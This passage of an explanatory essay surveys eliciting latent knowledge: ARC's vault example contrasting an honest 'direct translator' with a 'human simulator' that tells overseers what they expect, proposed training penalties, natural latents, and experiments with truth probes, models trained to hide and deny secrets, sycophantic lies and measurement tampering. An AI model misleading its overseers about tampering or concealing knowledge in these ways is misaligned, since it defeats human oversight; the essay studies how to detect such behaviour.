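|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Here | Here | Here |
| Thieves take it and leave an empty stand | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Thieves take it and put up a fake that visibly tears | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Thieves take it and put up a perfect fake | Not in the training data | Gone | Here |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, so both fit the training data equally well. The direct translator in effect applies a correct φ to one question at a time, while the human simulator treats (c) as "diamond here".

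Christiano and colleagues did not expect real networks to contain tidy Bayes nets, so they looked for a method that would work however the predictor reasons. They tested proposals in a game between a "builder", who suggests a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker", who describes a possible case in which that training would produce a bad reporter. The builder loses if the case is plausible, even if it is unlikely, but the breaker must find an answer that is clearly wrong and that the predictor in some sense knows to be wrong. Because unlikely cases count, a counterexample is a reason not to rely on a method, but only weak evidence about how often the method would fail in practice.

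### Errors in the labels

So far the owner has made no mistakes. But suppose the owner labels 10,000 evenings and misses three fakes. A perfect human simulator reproduces all 10,000 labels, including the three mistakes, while a perfect direct translator reproduces only 9,997. Ordinary training will then select the simulator because it explains the labels better.

Some writers have treated this as the main obstacle. Christiano and colleagues read Yudkowsky as tentatively hopeful about present-day machine learning, but as expecting that, for a powerful enough AI, the best explanation of the labels will always involve modelling the person who made them. They themselves considered the difficulty less fundamental and suggested several remedies. Training could penalise an answer only if a person is confident that some alternative is better, so that it doesn't reward the reporter for copying people's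 arbitrary habits. A second AI could point out how a label might be wrong, so that people leave doubtful cases unlabelled. Researchers could also look for the few examples that most influence whether training produces a simulator, and recheck or discard them.

With a billion labels, these remedies must bring the error rate below one in a billion for the expected number of mistakes to be less than one, though a method that needs only 10,000 labels can tolerate a far higher rate. Christiano and colleagues set aside the question of label errors because the two reporters would still score equally well on perfect labels. A method that favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect would probably still favour it with a small number of errors.

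### Getting answers that the owner could not give

One way to break the tie is to find correct labels for cases that a person watching the video would get wrong. Suppose someone plans a theft and tries to fool an observer of similar ability. From a list of a hundred possible weaknesses in the camera software, the planner thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer checks for 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. If the planner supplies the label, the direct translator will match it, but a reporter that imitates the observer won't.

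However, the planner's trick still uses only ideas that people understand. A different bad reporter could do inference in the human net more thoroughly than any person, checking all one hundred weaknesses. Its answers would match the planner's labels except when the predictor itself had missed the trick, and then the direct translator would be wrong too. This reporter would still miss tampering that depends on something absent from the human net, such as a fact about transistors that lets harmless-looking operations corrupt the computer's memory.

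People could learn about transistors, and AI assistants could help them learn faster. Several proposals for training such assistants safely, including debate between AIs, rely on breaking a hard task into pieces small enough for people to check. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that these proposals work. If they do, the people planning thefts would know much more and could produce labels that a reporter limited to the old human net would fail to match.

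The trouble is that teaching people everything the predictor has learned may be too expensive. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, and nobody has to understand the adjustments. Science adds to human knowledge in steps that people do understand. There is no reason to expect both to find the same facts with the same effort. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, might be much cheaper to train than a system that could explain why a protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that adds little to the cost of training an AI, partly to remove the economic incentive to skip it. Within that budget, the predictor may have learned things that the assistants have no time to teach. A reporter that uses the best model people could learn in the time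 available would then pass every test but miss any tampering that people could not recognize using that model.

A more speculative proposal, imitative generalisation, uses the efficiency of gradient descent to improve the human net directly. It searches for the change to people's beliefs that would let them predict the videos best. People then adopt the improved net, plan thefts with it and label the results. If this worked perfectly, people would have as good a model as the training budget allowed.

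The best net for predicting videos may contain no node for "diamond" or "robber". Someone who adopted it could predict every pixel but be unable to say whether the diamond was in the vault. Christiano and colleagues compared this to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our whole universe. People might study the code until they found the parts that correspond to everyday objects, and the right match might be obvious once they saw it. That hope is reasonable, but the ELK report doesn't explain how they would recognise the match. Without an explanation, the builder still faces the original problem of choosing φ.

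### Preferring one reporter by its form

If both reporters match the labels, training could choose between them by how they work. Many machine learning methods already add a penalty to the errors they try to minimise:

total loss = errors on labelled questions + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. When two reporters make no errors, training favors the one with the smaller penalty, so the task is to find a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

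Penalizing complexity seems a natural way to favour a direct translator over a human simulator, but it may stop working as the predictor's net gets larger. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, and that model stays the same size. A direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, but those definitions can grow with the net without any obvious limit.

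Christiano and colleagues illustrated this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead, where each cell's next state depends on its current state and how many of its neighbours are alive. In their example, the inhabitants of this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and think in terms of objects that stay still, flicker or move. The predictor tracks individual cells. To report an object, the direct translator has to store its exact pattern, so an object of a million cells takes about a thousand times as much description as one of a thousand cells. The human simulator has to store only how the object behaves, and a description such as "moves diagonally" is the same length whatever the object's size, so the simulator is simpler for large enough objects.

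A penalty on computation has a similar problem at first. With 10¹³ nodes in the predictor's net, the direct translator may have to read so many of them to answer one question that it uses more computation than running the human model. But inference can be extremely hard even in a small net, and the direct translator can reuse the results of hard inference the predictor has already done. A dataset full of questions that are hard to answer from the video alone might therefore give the direct translator a lasting advantage. Christiano and colleagues could not rule this out, and regarded their counterexample to this penalty as much weaker than the earlier ones. It is difficult to find questions that are hard for the simulator but easy for the translator, since a question about an encrypted message, for example, might be too hard for both.

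They also considered when the predictor computes each value. It computes the video last, so a reporter that relies on the video has to wait. Suppose a thief puts up a screen that tears an hour later. The direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed it, while the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the owner will see a clue. Penalising the reporter both for using late values and for its own computation would favour the translator here.

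But the order of events can be reversed. A thief might first rig the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and only later decide whether to steal it. After the first step, the predictor can already predict that the owner will never see a problem, but not whether the diamond will be there. A reporter under pressure to answer early could stop as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that the owner will believe it is safe, so it would answer "here" before the theft.

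Training could also penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A direct translator is like a dictionary, which works for only one pair of languages. It might report a diamond when the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would produce nonsense with a predictor that used those nodes differently. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way, so the penalty would apply to it. The idea is that a good dictionary also contains a lot of information about the predictor, so its length should not count fully against it.

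A simulator could get round this by storing a description of one particular predictor, quickly checking for a match, and answering nonsense if the check fails, so that it works with only that predictor. The description takes up space, which restores the translator's advantage if the predictor is complicated. But the description could be short, since the whole physics of the Game of Life fits into three rules. This counterexample too is incomplete, because a real predictor must also represent the starting state of its world, which is not simple and includes facts about the people in it. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would rescue the penalty but did not consider the matter settled.

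### Catching inconsistent stories

The last penalty in the series compares a reporter's answers across many cases. The human simulator treats each video separately, so its answers may be inconsistent with one another.

Suppose that certain plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. The owner can see this but thinks nothing of it. In fact it corrupts the camera, and the predictor knows that 49% of these plans end in successful tampering and 1% in the vault stopping the thieves. The screen will therefore show a diamond about half the time. The owner would expect tampering in 1% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, so on seeing a diamond the owner considers the two explanations equally likely. Averaged over all the plans, the reporters give these answers:

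| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | 6% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Tampering and safety almost never occur together in the simulator's answers because either one is enough to explain the picture, even though nothing in the world connects the two. A penalty on such patterns would count against the simulator.

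Requiring a reporter's answers to be consistent might also make lying harder. Detectives question suspects separately because two people struggle to keep a false story consistent when neither knows what the other has been asked. Theoretical computer science has a precise version of this, in which a weak examiner can check far harder claims by questioning two powerful witnesses who cannot communicate than by questioning one. Similarly, telling the truth might be the easiest way for a reporter to stay consistent with its own answers in a vast number of other cases.

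The breaker's reply is a reporter that starts with the simulator's answers, detects suspicious patterns and adjusts the answers to remove them. The reporter needs information about where the owner's expectations are wrong. A model twice the size of the human net might reveal enough of these errors to avoid running the full predictor many times. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human net, running this intermediate model takes very little computation by comparison. Christiano and colleagues described this argument as "very far from watertight" and thought that some consistency check might well give the direct translator a large advantage in computation.

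They also thought that several weak penalties might work together. If the best-scoring reporter combined a direct translator with shortcuts that sometimes mislead, imitative generalisation might learn the two separately, and people could discard the shortcuts. They put the chance of this approach working below 50%. For anyone who had to use a powerful AI immediately, they recommended training many different reporters and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. A bad reporter will usually err by saying what a person would believe, so even one report of tampering should be taken seriously, as long as nobody has rewarded the reporters for raising alarms.

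### Matching two models by their dynamics

Ten years earlier, de Blanc had proposed a way to find φ without labels, by looking for a translation between an agent's old and new models that makes them behave as similarly as possible. He used two maps, φ from new states to old ones and φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, though φ⁻¹ need not be an exact inverse of φ. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting directly in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc measured the differences by Kullback–Leibler divergence, added them up and searched for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

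He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept improving them in small steps. The best result from ten runs was:

| Place in the new model | Translation into the old model |
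|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The agent will therefore go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. Translating an old state into the new model and back loses little information, since an end state always returns to the same end and a middle state returns to the same place about 85% of the time.

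Christiano and colleagues objected that the method prefers the wrong translation when something has fooled the sensors. The vault shows why. In (c), the camera shows a diamond. According to the owner's model, the camera shows a diamond when the diamond is here and an empty stand when it is gone. If φ translates (c) as "diamond here" with probability q, the disagreement about the picture is

D = −ln q

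The disagreement is 0 when q is 1, about 2.3 when q is 0.1, and grows without limit as q approaches 0, so the correct translation, q = 0, is the worst possible by this measure. If the owner's model allowed a 1% chance of a misleading picture, the correct translation would have a disagreement of 4.6 and the wrong one only 0.01.

The corridor contains no deception, and its two models match on what each end looks like. De Blanc's method relies on the sensors to identify the state, so it works in the corridor but fails in the vault. It would also require too much computation for large models.

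### Why matching the answers is weak evidence

We can also use logic to show how little the labels determine. Suppose we treat the owner's answers as a list of sentences about the predictor's internal values. A reporter then interprets the sentences by assigning each word to something inside the predictor, and training looks for an interpretation that makes the sentences true.

Such interpretations are easy to find. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard language for statements about objects and their properties, is true under some interpretation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a suitable interpretation exists inside one particular network, but a large network contains many values from which to build one. Suppose it contains a million yes-or-no values unrelated to the diamond, and each has an even chance of matching any given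 label. After 10 labelled evenings, about 1,000 of them will match every label by luck. After 30, probably none will. But the values form about 500 billion pairs, and for roughly 470 of those pairs, the rule "the diamond is here if these two values are equal" will still fit all 30 labels.

More labels and a preference for simple rules will remove these chance matches, but not the human simulator, which matches the labels for a systematic reason. A reporter could even work out what the owner would say and then construct an interpretation of the predictor that makes that answer true. It would technically be translating, since every answer would be true of something in the network, but in (c) it would mislead the owner just as a simulator does.

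This suggests that training should take account of the predictor's structure as well as the answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the inner workings of networks, could label parts of the predictor directly and follow how each part developed during training. Christiano and colleagues considered this work very close to their own. They asked how researchers would decide which interpretation was correct, particularly when a human concept is a complicated function of the network's values and a reporter can in effect invent the structure people are looking for. A precise answer would also be a way to train an honest reporter.

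### ARC's work since 2021

In the ELK report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would completely change the situation. He and his colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to a solution or clearly understand why the problem was hard. They were no longer sure that the problem contained any fundamental difficulty.

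The researchers were most excited about an approach they admitted was vague. Both reporters may give consistent answers, but for different reasons. The direct translator's answers fit together because the predictor's structure matches human concepts, while the simulator's do because it searches for a story that people will find consistent. A method that could identify the reason might tell the reporters apart, but nobody had a definition of a "reason" that a computer could use.

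Much of the later research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has been about finding one. According to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), an ARC paper, Christiano and others asked in 2022 whether there is a general framework for estimating quantities by deduction when a full proof can't be found. ARC has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how a program behaves. It also published a paper on backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model. A copy of its homepage on Longterm Wiki describes the search for formal explanations of neural networks as the most promising approach to the agenda in the ELK report.

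In the comments on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a critic argued that ARC had only vague associations to justify basing its whole programme on "heuristic explanations", its term for such deductive estimates, and called for more testing on real networks. An ARC researcher said this was probably the best critique the agenda had received, and agreed that ARC had focused too much on a very specific version of the idea.

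ARC has since adopted a more testable goal. The simplest way to find out how often a network does something is to run it on many random inputs and count. This works badly for rare events, since something that happens once in a billion runs will probably not show up in a million. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents a conjecture that any quantity people can estimate by random sampling can be estimated at least as well by analysing the network's structure. ARC reported unusually fast theoretical progress in 2025, and the 2026 paper gives a proof and experiments for one case. Its method estimates the average output of certain simple, wide networks much more efficiently than sampling.

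The result holds, but those networks have random weights. They have not learned anything yet, so they contain no concept of a diamond to translate.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he described a plan to explain how trained networks produce their behaviour, use the explanations to predict what they will do in new situations, and train them on those predictions. The plan depends on every striking regularity in a computation having an explanation, as mathematicians and physicists tend to assume. He thought this very likely. It also depends on the explanation being not much harder to find than the regularity, so that a search like gradient descent could find both. He thought this less likely than not, and gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

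Christiano still expected explanations to help with the original problem, because training could then take into account the causes of what the sensors show. In the vault example, training could reward a picture of a diamond only when the picture has its usual cause, a diamond in front of the camera. ARC had not spent much time on this step recently, because he thought finding explanations at all would be harder.

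## Whether trained models contain human concepts that can be found

ARC's counterexamples don't show that trained models use concepts very different from ours. If a model mostly uses human concepts, φ could be very simple. The AI in the vault would have some internal quantity that tracks whether the diamond is there, and a few labelled evenings might be enough to find it.

### Natural abstractions

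John Wentworth, who posed the pointers problem, also developed the main theoretical reason for optimism that trained models contain human concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world makes some concepts much more useful than others, so different minds that learn about the same world will end up with roughly the same ones. For example, a litre of air contains far too many molecules to track, and their collisions soon scramble any information about a particular molecule. A person, an alien or a neural network predicting the air on the far side of the container can use the temperature and ignore nearly everything else.

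Wentworth and Lorell (2025) observed in *Natural Latents* that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Wentworth and Lorell wanted a guarantee beyond this everyday evidence, so they proved a theorem about when one agent's concept must exist in another agent's model.

Take the two agents to be the owner and the AI. Both predict the same two observations, X₁ and X₂, and they agree on the probability of every combination. In the vault, X₁ could be the picture on the screen and X₂ what a hand feels when it reaches for the diamond. Each agent uses a latent variable Λ to explain why the observations go together, and the two agents may use different ones. The explanation must be complete, which means that for anyone who knows Λ, one observation gives no further information about the other:

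P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

This condition is called mediation. A second condition, redundancy, requires that either observation alone reveals Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because it can be estimated from any reasonably large chunk of the gas and, once it is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about those of a distant chunk.

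By the theorem, if the owner's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any AI variable that satisfies mediation. Either observation alone reveals the owner's variable, so the two observations share that information. Mediation means that the AI's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must contain that information. No weaker condition gives the same guarantee, because the AI could use X₁ or X₂ as its latent variable, and both always satisfy mediation. The owner's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

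This looks like what the vault needs, since φ would then exist for "diamond here" however strange the rest of the AI's model might be. The difficulty is with the fake picture. Suppose the owner and the AI agree on these probabilities:

| Situation | Probability | Picture | What the hand feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Diamond here | 70% | Diamond | Diamond |
| (b) Diamond gone | 29% | Empty stand | Nothing |
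| (c) Diamond gone, fake picture | 1% | Diamond | Nothing |

The picture no longer shows for certain whether the diamond is here. It leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty on average, compared with 0.88 bits before anyone looks. In the approximate version of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, if mediation is exact and redundancy fails by at most ε bits, the AI's variable leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about the owner's. That limit is about 0.15 bits here, and an AI whose only latent variable is the picture is well within it. But this variable has the same value in (a) and (c), so no function of it can translate both correctly.

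The theorem limits only the average error, all of which could fall on (c). The average is small because (c) is rare, but an AI that plans to fake the picture can make (c) common. If the owner has never thought of (c), the theorem doesn't apply to such a plan, because the owner and the AI no longer agree about what a hand would feel.

Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only when the observations are independent given some fact that can be determined with certainty from any one of them. The theorem shows that a function exists, but it doesn't limit how complicated the function is or show how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. They expected minds to converge on these variables in practice, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how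 the observations are related, and a system with limited capacity should tend to keep it. This argument is informal, and experiments on trained networks might support or undermine it.

### Whether networks converge

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation of that input. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models get better, their representations become more alike, even between text models and image models. They suggested that the representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

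Whether larger models represent inputs more similarly depends partly on how researchers measure similarity. One method finds each input's nearest neighbours in two models' representations and counts how many neighbours they share. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities between inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) challenged the original evidence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises its finding that model size and combining scores across layers can both inflate measured similarity. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for similarity expected by chance, the trend largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures but remained for nearest neighbours. As models grew larger, their representations increasingly placed the same inputs close together, but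 did not increasingly match in the distances between them.

Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that applying the correction to the best score over many layers can itself remove the global trend. They concluded that global convergence remains an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. In models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, trained networks had an average CKA of 0.612, while randomly initialised, untrained networks had 0.864. The paper attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture, and finds that similarity is strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning fails. The higher score for untrained networks is a reason to doubt raw CKA scores. But untrained networks have no concepts to share, so the comparison may reveal more about CKA than about what trained models learn.

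*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence that models are converging overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what they are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that without a criterion for what a representation is about, researchers may mistake spurious correlations for a shared picture of the world.

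The agreement about neighbours seems fairly solid and is some evidence for natural abstractions, but φ requires much more. Two models can place a photograph of a diamond near photographs of other gems and still differ about the vault. The photograph is the same in (a) and (c), so the difference has to come from what the AI knows about the actions that led there. World models that take actions into account would be a better test, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such models as largely unexplored. These studies also compare networks only with each other, so they do not test any translation into human concepts, whether or not people could check it.

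An older study, *Asking without Telling* (2020), compared human categories with those that the language models BERT and ELMo had formed without being given labels. Some of the models' categories matched existing human ones, such as whether a name refers to a person. Others went beyond the standard categories, such as a distinction between large and small numbers. People could easily check both kinds, so the study shows only that human concepts can exist in a network alongside others.

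### When the concepts differ

A mismatch in concepts can cause errors in value inference even in a very small world. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, built three grid mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Blue blocks three squares wide stood in the way, but some of their squares were lighter blue "notches" that a person could walk through. Some simulated people used the notches, while others treated every block as solid. A person who preferred the pink goal but didn't understand notches could reach it in only one of the three mazes, and went to the yellow goal in the other two.

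An ordinary IRL program assumed that everyone knew about the notches. It concluded, with confidence, that this person preferred yellow. A second program inferred the person's reward and their understanding of the maze together, and correctly concluded that the person preferred pink. Rane and colleagues then showed the same routes to 100 participants and asked which goal each person preferred:

| Did the simulated person understand notches? | Preferred goal | Participants who answered correctly |
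|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pink | 99% |
| Yes | Yellow | 98% |
| No | Yellow | 98% |
| No | Pink | 70% |

The participants' answers correlated at 0.97 with the second program's and 0.76 with the ordinary program's. Both figures seem to be based on only these four cases, so the better evidence is that 70% of participants allowed for the missing concept, though the other 30% made the same mistake as ordinary IRL.

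Rane and colleagues also gave a limit on how much a machine can lose by ignoring the person's concepts:

loss ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² × D

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, R_max is the largest reward in any state, and D is the largest difference between the real effects of an action and the effects the person plans with. The first part of the formula is 90 times R_max at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 times R_max at γ = 0.99. A small misunderstanding can therefore be very harmful when the distant future matters, although most cases will be far from this limit.

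As in the vault example, the machine has a distinction that the person lacks. But the researchers told the second program in advance that a person might miss the notches, and both sides described the maze using the same squares. Rane and colleagues said their hard-coded model would clearly be insufficient in real settings, which have countless more features. Every case had a known answer, so the experiment did not test cases that people could not check.

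Robots often have the opposite problem, lacking a concept that the person has. Andreea Bobu, Andi Peng and colleagues have studied this as a mismatch between human and robot representations. For instance, a robot carrying a mug of coffee may represent how efficient its path is but not how far the mug tilts. If someone pushes its arm to keep the mug upright, the robot has no good way to interpret the correction.

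In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), Bobu and colleagues had people teach a robot the feature missing from its reward function. A person guided the robot's arm from positions where the feature was strong to positions where it was weak, and the robot learned the feature from these movements and added it to its reward function. In experiments with a real robot arm and a user study in simulation, this method took less data and generalised better than learning the whole reward from demonstrations. It is a practical way to extend a machine's ontology, but the teacher has to recognise the feature in every example, so an owner watching the screen could not use it to teach the difference between (a) and (c).

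### Reading knowledge that a model does not state

Other experiments examine what a trained language model represents in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which computes a score as a weighted sum of the activations, using fixed weights. Researchers choose the weights so that true statements score high and false ones score low. If human concepts correspond to simple directions in a network, a probe is about the simplest form φ could take.

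Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In addition problems with "Bob", for example, the models accepted an answer whose first digit was one too high. The researchers trained 96 of these quirky models, one for each pairing of 8 base models with 12 sets of questions. They trained probes on the easiest questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on the hardest questions with "Bob".

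The probe faces a version of the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator. In Alice's prompts, "the correct answer" and "what the model is about to say" are the same thing, so the labels fit both. In Bob's prompts they differ. Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A probe that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. They then calculated how much of the gap between a probe trained on Bob's errors and one trained on the truth the new probe had recovered:

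(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 75%

When the test questions did not have to be harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89%. These results came from the middle layers. In later layers, probes sometimes tracked what the model was going to say instead. The ambiguity in the labels therefore affected the probes, but choosing the right layer mostly resolved it.

Methods that used no labels did worse. One searches for a direction along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to one. It recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on everything, even though the ability to use unlabelled data was supposed to be its advantage. A detector that flagged unusual activations did much better, distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

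This is encouraging, but Mallen and colleagues did not test questions that experts cannot answer. They explained that they could not have measured success without correct answers. The "hard" questions were the most difficult quarter of each set, such as sums with larger numbers. Training also rewarded each model for giving the right answers as Alice, which favoured representing those answers in a form that people use.

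### Whether one direction stands for truth

Later experiments tested whether a probe trained on one kind of statement works on others, with seemingly conflicting results. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained separate probes for different tasks on a 7-billion-parameter model. Most pairs of probes pointed in nearly unrelated directions and transferred poorly. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes trained on simple facts also work on negated ones. They failed on all six topics with the smallest Llama 2 model but worked on all six with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

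Model size and the choice of layer may explain much of this. The study with poor transfer used the final layer of a small model, where Mallen and colleagues' results suggest transfer would be poor. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe can be nearly perfect on simple facts by layer 4 and still label almost all negated facts incorrectly, marking true statements as false. The same kind of probe classified both well in the middle layers.

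*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a problem that choosing a better layer might not fix. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but probes trained on sycophantic lies, which tell people what they want to hear, did not work on those five. Probes trained on another unusual kind of lie scored about 0.28, well below guessing. Yet a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so a direction that works for every kind can exist even when the available labels are not enough to find it. An owner who has labels for (a) and (b) but none for (c) is in this position. Sycophancy is also the closest of these cases to a human simulator, and the extra training that turns a language model into a chat assistant made sycophancy less aligned with the other kinds of falsehood.

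*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) notes that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether it is true. In the vault, "the diamond is here" is a very likely statement whenever the screen shows a diamond, even if the diamond is gone. All of these studies used statements already known to be true or false.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reported that training without human labels can match or exceed human supervision on a variety of tasks. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argued that the usual test data make such methods look better than they are. They built three kinds of dataset, in which something stood out more than truth did, the training examples were unbalanced, or some questions had no definite answer. No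 method was reliable on any of the three. Methods that learn from easy examples and apply what they learn to harder ones were also unreliable, and combining methods helped only partly. The first kind of dataset is the most relevant to the vault, because what the owner will believe may stand out more than where the diamond is. Here too, the researchers needed known answers to score the methods.

Tampering may be easier to detect than truth in general. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger and colleagues, trained models to predict several measurements of an outcome. A method could learn only from cases where the measurements were accurate, and then had to predict the outcome in cases where they were not. This is close to the fake picture, since the method had no labels for cases with tampering. The researchers knew the true outcomes but withheld them from the method.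 They hoped that real and faked successes would leave different patterns inside the model even when the measurements agreed. For instance, a real diamond produces every frame of the video in the same way, while a fake needs some other cause. They called this view quite speculative.

### Secrets and trained readers

A model may also contain knowledge that it does not state. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt. They recovered the word both with ordinary questioning strategies and with tools that inspect the model's activations.

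*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) followed this with a harder benchmark, which used three families of models that acted on secret information but denied having it. One family wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective techniques wrote the opening words of the model's answer and let the model continue, which didn't require examining its internals. The models concealed the secrets but could use human concepts without difficulty. The researchers had planted every secret, so they could check every guess.

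Some newer tools are much closer to ARC's reporter. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) found that these oracles work in settings quite unlike their training, and that more varied training improves them further. One of its examples is a model that keeps a word secret. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training on activations from such models can, surprisingly, leave an oracle unable to detect particular concepts. Researchers noticed this because they knew which word to look for.

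A natural language autoencoder is designed to work without labelled answers. One network describes an activation in words, and another reconstructs the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sets out tests of whether these descriptions reveal information that a model cannot or will not state. In one test, the model reads English essays by native speakers of nine different languages. To check that the model cannot or will not state the writer's native language, the researchers first ask for it in 32 different ways.

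This test is clever because the essay collection records the answer, which most readers of an essay could not guess. That brings it closer than most tests to a case that people could not check for themselves. However, the reward does not rule out descriptions that carry enough information to rebuild the activation but mislead a person who reads them. This could happen, for instance, if the two networks use ordinary words with meanings that only they share.

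### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues, in a paper of July 2026 called *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for human concepts in a different way. They measured how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model says at that point or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts:

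J = average of (change in the final layer / change in this layer)

Their method, which they called the Jacobian lens, uses J to calculate a direction for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. When the activations point strongly in that direction, the model is disposed to output the word if an occasion arises.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" before the model had answered. When they replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, the model said it had been thinking of rugby. They then split the representations of many concepts into a part that the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part made up only 6 to 7% of the variation. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

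The readable part also matters for reasoning. When the researchers suppressed it, the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on problems that require several unwritten reasoning steps fell to nearly zero. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares this activity to the thoughts that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning.

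This is probably the best evidence so far that a capable model reasons partly in concepts that people have words for. If the AI in the vault were a language model that had to reason about the fake picture, the lens might well show a word like "fake". In behavioural tests, Gurnee and colleagues saw "fake" and "fictional" when a model seemed to recognise that its situation was artificial, even if it never said so.

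But the lens can only return words from the model's vocabulary, so its human words are no evidence that the model lacks other concepts. The evidence that the model has human concepts comes from the swaps and suppressions. The lens misses most of the model's activity, including some that carries knowledge the model uses. For example, a model can break lines at the right length even though the length doesn't show up in the lens until someone asks about it. The lens also works less well for concepts that need several words, and its readings sometimes make no sense to anyone. Gurnee and colleagues said they were not comfortable claiming that monitoring the lens would be enough to catch a misaligned plan. In their tests, they knew the relevant concept or could work it out, so we don't know how well the lens would work where people could not.

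Even a clear reading doesn't fully translate the model's concepts into human ones. If "diamond" appears in the lens on an evening when the screen shows a diamond, the word could stand for the diamond itself or for its picture. To find out which, researchers would need evenings when only one of them is present.

### What a language model's understanding provides

This worry may seem excessive to anyone who has talked to a current language model. If we describe situation (c) to such a model and ask whether the diamond is still in the vault, the answer will be no. The model was trained on a great deal of human writing about theft, forgery and cameras, and it uses the word "diamond" much as we do.

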